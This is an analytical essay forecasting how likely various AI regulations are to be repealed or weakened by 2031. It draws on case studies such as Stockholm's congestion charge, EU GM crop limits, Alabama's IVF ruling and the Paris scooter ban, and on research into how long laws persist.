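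A more serious problem is that many of these rules are famous because someone reversed them, and choosing cases this way can create a false pattern. Suppose users feel the burden of 100 rules but not of another 100, and 20 rules in each group are repealed. Feeling the burden then makes no difference to repeal. But if journalists report all 20 repeals in the first group, because they followed an outcry, and only 5 in the second, users will have felt the burden in 80 percent of the known repeals, compared with 50 percent of the rules that lasted. Reporting alone would produce a gap of 30 percentage points, larger than the 21-point gap in the table.

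Hindsight affects the scores too. A reader who knows that Colorado passed a lighter law will tend to say that a lighter option was available, but is unlikely to think of compromises that a legislature never considered. It would be better to have two people who don't know the outcome score each rule from documents written before it.

Finally, some rows cover more repeals than others. Helmet laws take up one row, although more than two dozen states repealed them. If each state had its own row, the burden people felt would look decisive, but mostly because of one change in federal policy.

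### A prediction for four test cases

The two most promising features, felt cost and a lighter alternative, can be combined into a score that gives definite predictions. A rule gets two points for each "yes" and one for each "partly". Rules with three or four points are predicted to fall, and those with zero or one to last. Two points give no prediction. This formula makes a prediction for 12 of the 21 rules, and 10 of those predictions are correct. But it was bound to do well on the cases that suggested it, so testing it requires cases that played no part in finding the pattern.

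| Test case | Cost felt | Lighter rule | Points | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's congestion charge | Yes | Partly: a lower charge | 3 | Falls |
| EU limits on growing genetically modified crops | No, for shoppers | No, for the first two decades | 0 | Lasts |
| Alabama ruling that halted fertility treatment | Yes | Yes: protect clinics without settling the status of embryos | 4 | Falls |
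| Paris ban on rental scooters | Yes | Yes: stricter conditions for operators | 4 | Fails at the vote or falls soon after |

The outcomes of all four are public, so this isn't a blind test. But setting the formula first at least makes clear what counts as a miss.

### Stockholm: a charge that gained support

Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into or out of the inner city in January 2006, in a trial that ended on July 31. That September, residents voted on whether to bring the charge back, and 53 percent were in favor. The formula predicts the opposite result, because drivers had just spent seven months paying for something that used to be free.

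Support for the charge kept growing after the vote. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote. Among decided respondents, support fell from 43 percent in 2004 to 34 percent in 2005, just before the trial. It then rose to 53 percent in April 2006, 65 percent in late 2007 and 68 percent in 2011. By 2013, the parties that had opposed the charge had agreed to raise it substantially.

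Eliasson found that people's beliefs about the charge's effects changed too little to explain the rise in support, even though traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 percent and congestion by 30 to 50 percent. By 2011, those beliefs had returned to roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge did nothing, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15 to 53 percent.

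Experience therefore favored the restriction, but mostly not because people noticed a benefit. Eliasson thinks the referendum and a decision to spend the revenue on a new road helped turn the charge from a moral dispute about cars into a technical matter. Loss aversion may also have turned people against the charge before the trial and in favor of it afterwards, when removing it would have brought back traffic jams.

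Support for Stockholm's congestion charge was lowest just before it began. Colorado and the EU weakened their AI rules at the same stage, just before the rules were due to take effect. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* notes that Edinburgh voted before its proposed charge took effect, and a clear majority rejected it. The group campaigns for cleaner transport and favors this comparison, and the two cities differ in other ways. But Eliasson cites research that found opinion in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, was similar to opinion in Stockholm before the trial.

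Who could vote also mattered here. Some suburban municipalities held their own non-binding votes, and when these are all combined with Stockholm's, a majority opposed the charge. But these suburbs were far from representative, because only places where polls already showed opposition held a vote.

### Genetically modified crops: decades of limits

The formula correctly predicts that Europe's limits on growing genetically modified (GM) crops would last, because shoppers lost nothing they could notice. The EU approved an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 in 1998. In 2015, it was still the only GM crop that European farmers grew, mainly in Spain and Portugal, according to Scientific American's *New E.U. Law Lets Nations Ban Gene-Modified Crops*.

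That year a new law let member states opt out of growing crops that the EU had approved. Nineteen of the 28 demanded a ban on MON 810 in all or part of their territory, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Monsanto, the maker of MON 810, did not object to any of the demands.

Survey evidence suggests why so few people minded. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, used a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries and sorted them by whether they thought GM food had risks and benefits:

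| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Attitude to GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and no benefit | 62% | 83% opposed |
| Both risk and benefit | 18% | 52% in favor |
| Benefit and no risk | 14% | 81% in favor |
| Neither | 6% | Not analyzed further |

Among people who saw a risk, support for GM food was at least 35 points higher if they also saw a benefit. Among people who saw a benefit, support was 29 points lower if they also saw a risk. So the lack of a benefit mattered at least as much as the fear of harm. This is a correlation, and people who already disliked GM food may have been unwilling to say it had any benefit. But it fits the idea that a precaution is unlikely to be repealed while nobody misses what it prevents.

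The EU has since loosened its limits for newer methods of gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with these methods fell under the old GM rules. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in July 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026. The Commission says the new rules will apply from July 17, 2028, and the old rules cover these plants until then.

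The change weakens the rules on GM plants. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding will be exempt from most GM requirements, though their seed bags must carry a label. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide don't qualify for the exemption. More heavily modified plants still need a risk assessment and authorization, and countries can still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers can't use either the exempt plants or the more heavily modified ones.

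Shoppers' experience of the benefits can't have driven this change, because the old rules had kept nearly all such crops out of European fields. The visible support came from business. Euroseeds' *Coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomes adoption of EU NGT Regulation* (2026) describes backing from groups across the food industry. Once a lighter rule had been drafted, the formula would have given two points and no prediction, as it does for Colorado's AI act and the EU's AI duties. Companies and officials weakened all three with little involvement from users.

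### Alabama: treatment resumes within three weeks

On February 16, 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law (Sidley Austin, *The legal environment for IVF and other assistive reproductive technology*, 2024). The case concerned embryos that a hospital patient had dropped on the floor. The ruling left in vitro fertilization (IVF) legal but exposed clinics to lawsuits, and three large providers paused treatment.

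This case gets the formula's maximum score, which correctly predicts a quick reversal. Legislators introduced a bill on February 27 and passed it on March 6, by 81 votes to 10 in the House and 29 to 1 in the Senate (full history in LegiScan's *AL SB159*, 2024). Governor Kay Ivey signed it that day, 19 days after the ruling, and one clinic planned to resume embryo transfers the next morning.

The political pressure came from people directly affected by the sudden loss of IVF treatment. *Alabama governor signs law that protects IVF providers from legal liability* (Chandler, 2024) describes patients and doctors who traveled to the capital and told legislators about abruptly canceled appointments. Few residents can have been in treatment at the time, so a legislature may act to protect a benefit even when few people are experiencing it directly. IVF's popularity with people who would never need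 it also helped.

Alabama also shows that support for a general principle can weaken when applying it causes a particular loss. The court relied on an amendment protecting the "rights of unborn children", which 59 percent of voters had approved in 2018. Six years later, legislators from the party that had promoted the amendment rushed to limit its consequences. General support for regulating AI could weaken in the same way.

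The legislature shielded clinics from lawsuits and prosecution but didn't change the legal status of embryos, and Republicans never brought a Democratic bill on that question to a vote. Avoiding the question made the law easier to pass, though anti-abortion groups still asked Ivey to veto it. Even with the law, the Mobile Infirmary hospital said it would stop offering IVF after December 2024 because of "litigation concerns", News From The States reported.

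### Paris: the riders stay home

Parisians voted overwhelmingly to ban rental scooters, although the formula predicts that a ban would fail. People took 20 million trips on the scooters there in 2022, according to Quartz's *Parisians overwhelmingly voted to ban rented electric scooters*. Riders who lived in the city could vote, three companies had strong reason to mobilize them, and stricter conditions were an obvious alternative to a ban.

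In a Paris vote on April 2, 2023, 89 percent of valid votes were against rental scooters, 91,385 to 11,256 (City of Paris, 2023). The ban took effect on September 1.

PBS's *Parisians eliminate e-scooter rentals in overwhelming vote* reports that only 7.46 percent of the city's 1.38 million registered voters turned out. The companies complained that a very small group had decided the vote. Deputy Sylvain Maillard objected in the Assemblée nationale that the city had offered no online or proxy voting and had opened very few polling stations. These limits probably favored determined opponents over casual riders, many of whom were young.

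But the users' side needed only about 80,000 more votes, or 6 percent of registered voters, to win. Riders had taken almost 1,800 trips the year before for every vote to keep the service. Some riders were surely tourists or too young to vote. Many others evidently liked scooters but didn't care enough to vote, while people who had to step around the scooters on the pavement cared more.

It's less clear how long Paris's ban on rental scooters will last. Paris Secret, a lifestyle site, wrote two years later that "free-floating machines" were making a comeback, but this doesn't establish that the city has lifted the ban. Meanwhile, officials announced an order in August 2026 that makes helmets compulsory for people who ride their own scooters, with a fine of €135 (DRIEAT Île-de-France (2026)).

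### The features that survive

The formula predicted the outcome correctly for Alabama and the GM crops but not for Stockholm and Paris, so it did no better than chance. It was wrong about both cities because voters chose rules even though they felt the burden of them. The ballots in both cities also offered only a choice between keeping something and getting rid of it, whereas legislators in Alabama and the EU could write a compromise.

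Three features still seem useful for a forecast, in this order of confidence:

1. *A lighter rule that the people deciding can adopt.* This had the largest gap in the comparison, and it fits both Alabama and the EU's change on gene editing. It applies mainly to legislatures and regulators. Austin's voters had a lighter rule in front of them in 2016 and rejected it.
2. *A higher authority that wants to act.* Having the power to override a rule is too common to predict anything. A legislature or president who already opposes the rule is a much better sign, as in Alabama, Texas and Indonesia. Confidence is lower here because it's easy to recognize a willing authority only after it has acted.
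3. *A sudden loss that users can't easily avoid.* Alabama and Indonesia reversed course within weeks or days. But Stockholm's drivers came to accept a cost they felt every day, and the scooter riders of Paris mostly didn't vote, so a felt cost is a weak sign unless the loss is both recent and serious.

The other five features did not clearly go with repeal, including the one most central to the erosion view, that a rule takes away something people already use. The Paris and Stockholm cases also strengthen the suspicion that the scoring should have counted a rule's defenders. Pedestrians in Paris wanted the pavements back, and politicians around Stockholm wanted the money for roads. This idea came partly from these cases, so testing it would require new ones.

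## How often laws are repealed, and the odds for AI rules

Forecasters can't use the 21 rules in that comparison to estimate how often restrictions are repealed, because many of them became famous when someone reversed them. A repeal rate has to come from a set of laws that researchers collected without regard to what happened to the laws later.

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford University, built such a collection from more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums after 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reports the main result, which is that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points.

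### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Popular policies are more likely to pass and probably also more likely to last, so comparing all winners with all losers would partly measure popularity. Freitas-Groff therefore used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the passage threshold, usually 50 percent. A measure with 50.5 percent of the vote is about as popular as one with 49.5 percent, and bad weather on election day could have switched their results. If narrow winners are much more likely than narrow losers to be in force decades later, the result of the vote must have caused the difference. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*.

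Many policies that narrowly failed later became law. Nebraska's seat belt law, for example, lost by 1,183 votes out of more than 535,000 in 1986, but the state had a new one by 1993. After 100 years, just under 40 percent of the policies that had narrowly failed were in force, compared with just under 80 percent of those that had narrowly passed.

The headline figure of 40 points is the difference between these two groups, not a survival rate. The gap would be the same if 95 percent of the winners and 55 percent of the losers were in force, or 50 percent and 10 percent, but the risk of repeal would be very different. The figure of nearly 80 percent is more useful for judging whether an existing rule will last.

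If about a fifth of the winning policies were no longer in force after 100 years, states repealed an average of about 0.2 percent a year. Repeals may have come mostly in the early years, but even if all of them had come at a steady rate over the first 20 years, that rate would have been about 1.1 percent a year. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a policy that a state repealed and later restored counts as in force.

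It is also hard to tell from these figures how often policies were weakened, because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. The data include too few policies of any one type to calculate a separate rate for rules on technology. Smaller data sets on Congress, state legislatures and foreign referendums showed similar persistence, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to American ballot measures.

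### Policies that affect many people

Freitas-Groff says that policies persisted less if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election campaign. The expected size of a policy's impact made no difference on either of two measures, one of which was its predicted effect on the state's budget.

This result suggests that people keep fighting over policies that affect them directly, but it doesn't show whether they mostly repeal old ones or mostly pass ones that failed the first time. Persistence here means the gap between the shares of narrow winners and narrow losers that end up in force, so it can shrink because more winners are repealed or because more losers pass later. Suppose that, among policies affecting many people, 80 percent of winners and 50 percent of losers end up in force, instead of 80 and 40 percent. Persistence falls from 40 points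 to 30 without any extra repeals. Freitas-Groff describes the effect as modest.

Freitas-Groff's explanation for persistence is that people stop thinking about a policy once the vote is over. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support. This is a problem for theories of policy feedback, and it makes Stockholm, where support for the congestion charge doubled, look unusual. If laws survive mainly because people stop thinking about them, prominent AI rules may be less secure than the average law, because people are unlikely to stop arguing about AI by 2031. An audit requirement that few voters have heard of could still survive through lack of attention.

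### Repeal in Congress

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, cataloged every major repeal by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012. They found 89, or about 1.3 for each two-year Congress. Major repeals are therefore rare, although this figure isn't a repeal rate because it leaves out how many laws Congress could have repealed. Attempts at repeal are much more common. Between 2013 and 2016, Congress held more than fifty votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and the law survived.

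Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* describes a comparison of bills introduced over 60 years, in which repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Legislators who write a new law can trade concessions until they have a majority. In a straight repeal, they can only keep the law or go back to what came before it, so they have much less to trade. A lighter substitute rule lets them bargain again, which may be why restrictions in the 21-rule comparison fell more often when one was available.

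The party in power and its degree of unity had the largest effects on repeal. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) found that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. Their model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, but would have made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers for the past decade. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

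Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. None of these predictors measures whether the public had come to like what a law restricted, so the research can't rule out that users had an influence. It suggests that a forecaster would learn more from a change in control of a legislature than from another ten-point rise in chatbot use, at least for rules that divide the parties. So far AI rules don't divide them as sharply as health insurance did. Majorities of both parties' voters told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

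The risk of repeal changes with a law's age. Ragusa also studied landmark federal laws from 1951 to 2006 and estimated the risk at each age. According to Good Authority, the risk rose for ten years after passage to about 13 percent per two-year Congress, then fell to perhaps 3 percent after 40 years. Ragusa counted a law as repealed if it lost at least one major provision, so many of these repeals would be weakenings by the definitions used here.

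The political conditions when a law passes also affect its stability. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined which significant federal laws Congress later amended. Laws were less durable if they passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. An AI law that both parties had to compromise on would therefore be easier to change, though not necessarily to weaken, since they counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it. After a law passes, however, disagreement between the chambers makes repeal less likely, as Ragusa and Birkhead found.

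### From a yearly rate to a five-year chance

If *h* is the yearly repeal rate, a law has a chance of 1 − *h* of surviving any given year. To last *t* years, it has to survive every one of them, so:

chance of repeal within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

A law with a 3 percent chance of repeal each year has about a 14 percent chance of being repealed within five years (1 − 0.97^5). At 9 percent a year, the five-year chance is about 38 percent.

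| Yearly repeal rate | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| 9% | 17% | 38% | 61% |

The 3 and 9 percent rates are illustrations and don't come from any data. The 1 percent rate is close to the higher of the two figures derived from Freitas-Groff's results.

The formula assumes the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for AI rules. Colorado and the EU both weakened theirs within about two years of adopting them, before the main duties began. Suppose a rule faces a 15 percent risk in each of its first two years and 2 percent a year after that. Its chance of falling is 32 percent within five years and 39 percent within ten. A steady risk that also gave 32 percent after five years would give 54 percent after ten. So a forecaster who observes only the early years, and assumes the same risk continues, could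 badly overstate the danger to rules that survive those years.

### Starting odds for AI rules

The odds below are our own estimates. They apply to rules governments had adopted by December 2026 and cover the five years to December 2031. We assume personal use of AI keeps rising.

For full repeal, we start from 1 percent a year, which gives 5 percent over five years. For the loss of any major part of a rule, we start from Ragusa's peak risk of 13 percent per Congress, which is 6.7 percent a year, or 29 percent over five years. The risk is lower in a law's early years, so we use 5 percent a year, which gives 23 percent over five years. Subtracting the 5 percent chance of full repeal leaves an 18 percent chance of weakening.

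We then add or subtract percentage points for the features of each kind of rule. The table shows these adjustments.

| Kind of restriction | Reason for the adjustment | Repeal | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on police use | Police miss the tool and can lobby to get it back | +6 | +10 |
| | The public distrusts surveillance, and some bans have gaps that police can use | −3 | −5 |
| Limit on access in schools | Some pupils and teachers miss the tool | +10 | +5 |
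| | Officials can change the rule without a legislature | +15 | +10 |
| | The rule ends unless officials renew it | +10 | 0 |
| | Parents have organized for it, and pupils can't vote | −5 | 0 |
| Duties on companies that deploy AI | Companies and some officials oppose it | +7 | +12 |
| | The main duties have not begun | 0 | +15 |
| | People like having notices and explanations | −2 | −5 |
| Safety duties on developers | Congress could override state laws | +8 | +7 |
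| | Some duties have not begun | 0 | +5 |
| | Users lose nothing they notice, so companies can't easily mobilize them | −3 | −5 |
| Local limit on data centers | Builders can make a better offer or ask the state to step in | +5 | +7 |
| | Voters chose the limit, and opposition has grown | −3 | −5 |

Adding these points to the starting odds gives a central estimate for each kind. The ranges around these estimates are wide because the size of each adjustment is a judgment that others could reasonably make differently.

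| Kind of restriction | Repealed or lapsed | Weakened only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on police use | 8% (4–15%) | 23% (15–35%) | 69% |
| Limit on access in schools | 35% (25–50%) | 33% (20–45%) | 32% |
| Duties on companies that deploy AI | 10% (5–20%) | 40% (25–55%) | 50% |
| Safety duties on developers | 10% (4–20%) | 25% (15–40%) | 65% |
| Local limit on data centers | 7% (3–15%) | 20% (10–30%) | 73% |

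A federal override counts as repeal if nothing comparable replaces the state rule, and as weakening if a less strict federal rule replaces it. "Neither" includes rules that governments strengthen or replace with equally strict ones.

### Why the odds differ

School limits have by far the highest odds of ending, mainly because a chancellor can lift one without asking a legislature, as New York's did in 2023. The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles will also lapse unless the districts act. But advocacy groups promoted sunset clauses in the late 1970s to shrink the US government, and *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* notes that legislatures extended most of the laws when they expired. Many of those laws presumably had agencies and beneficiaries who wanted to keep them. Parents support a one-year school rule, but nobody's job depends on it, so we still add ten points to its odds of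 ending.

These odds are for limits on children. If a democratic government blocked the main chatbots for adults, as Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, we would put the chance above 90 percent that the block would be gone or much weaker five years later. Far more people would miss the tools than did in 2023, and nearly all of them could vote.

We put the chance that duties on companies that deploy AI will be weakened further at 40 percent, which is lower than the recent record implies. Legislators weakened the two most prominent examples, Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties, within two years. Judging by those two alone, we would expect nearly every such rule to be weakened. Our estimate is lower because legislators have now removed or postponed much of what companies disliked, so companies have less to gain from another fight. However, neither set of duties has begun, and a second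 delay in Europe would not be surprising.

We can check our estimates for police bans against the record of past bans. In 2022, about 20 American cities and five states had some kind of ban on face recognition. New Orleans, Virginia and Vermont had weakened theirs in roughly the previous two years. If those were the only three, about 12 percent of bans weakened in two years, and at that rate about 27 percent would weaken in five. Our estimates for repeal and weakening add up to 31 percent. The two figures are close partly by luck, because crime was rising at the time and some changes in smaller cities may have gone unreported.

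Safety duties on developers are the hardest to judge, because one vote in Congress could override all the state laws at once. If California, New York and Illinois each faced an independent 10 percent risk of losing their laws, the chance that all three would lose them would be only 0.1 percent. If the whole risk came from a single federal override, that chance would be 10 percent. The second figure is probably much closer to the truth, since the state legislatures that passed these laws have shown little sign of wanting to repeal them. A company that plans for the average of these two possibilities will be wrong in either case.

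Local limits on data centers are the AI rules most like the referendums in Freitas-Groff's study, which is one reason to expect them to last. The main threat to these limits is money. In Morning Consult's poll, the offer of local benefits roughly halved opposition to a data center. A builder who could credibly offer such benefits might persuade a town to drop its limit, and some limits will end this way.

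### How much depends on users

The benefits ordinary users feel from AI account for very little of these estimates. They matter only for school limits, where they contribute 15 points of the 68% combined chance of repeal or weakening. Police officers' experience of face recognition adds 16 points to the estimate for police bans, but that depends on how many officers want the tool, not on how many people use chatbots.

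If the share of American adults who use AI reached 90 percent by 2031, we would raise the odds for school limits by perhaps five or ten points and leave the others almost unchanged. The Annenberg surveys suggest that heavy use might make people a little less eager for new regulation, but that is very different from campaigning to end an audit requirement. We would change the estimates much more if a popular company withdrew a chatbot from a state and convinced its users that a particular law was to blame, because a duty on developers would then become something close to a limit on access.

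### Checking the odds against a published forecast

For comparison, Ragusa estimated in 2010, soon after the Affordable Care Act passed, that the law had a 52 to 69 percent chance of losing at least one major provision, depending on which party went on to control Congress and the presidency. Ragusa expected the risk to be greatest about a decade later.

In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, and had campaigned against the Affordable Care Act for years. They failed to repeal it but cut the penalty for not having insurance to zero. That arguably counts as a success for the forecast under Ragusa's definition, and as a weakening of the law under ours. A forecaster who asked only whether the law would be repealed would have missed this change.

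Our combined odds for most AI rules are lower than Ragusa's, between 27 and 50 percent outside schools. Our odds cover five years, a shorter period than Ragusa's. Ragusa also points out that the health law's size gave opponents many provisions to attack, and most AI laws are far smaller. The EU's AI Act is a large law, and its high-risk duties are among the rules we expect to weaken most often.

Wording also matters in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A bet on whether Colorado would "repeal" its 2024 AI act could have been settled either way, because the legislature repealed and reenacted it. Before comparing a market's price with the odds above, a reader would have to check whether the market counts delays, replacements and court orders as repeal, and when the question closes.

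### A pause on training

A national pause on training more powerful AI models belongs in the same category as limits on computing power, but the odds for data centers are a poor guide to whether it would last. Today's chatbots would keep working during a pause. People would give up future products that nobody has used yet, so they could not miss them the way Tada's passengers missed their vans.

Several restrictions of this type have lasted a long time. British Columbia kept ride-hailing out for seven years, the United States banned commercial drones for about as long before granting the first exemptions, and Europe has kept nearly all genetically modified crops out of its fields for decades. In each case, few local people had experienced the technology's benefits.

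The companies affected by a pause would know what they were losing, and they have far more money at stake than the drone industry had in 2007. They could also make the loss easier for others to imagine, for example by saying that their next model would speed up research on a particular disease. Patients might then campaign against the pause, much as IVF patients campaigned in Alabama. Their campaign would be weaker, because they would have only a company's prediction to point to, whereas the Alabama patients had lost real appointments. But if another country kept training and released better models, people could see what they were missing.

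A pause would probably also have an end date, and officials would have an obvious lighter rule to replace it with, such as permits for training runs that pass a safety test. We estimate a 35 to 70 percent chance that a national pause would be gone or weaker five years after its adoption. The range is wide because there is no close precedent and because much depends on whether other countries join. Early pressure to end the pause would come almost entirely from companies and officials worried about foreign competitors. Users would add to it later, if at all, once they had seen a product they were not allowed to have.
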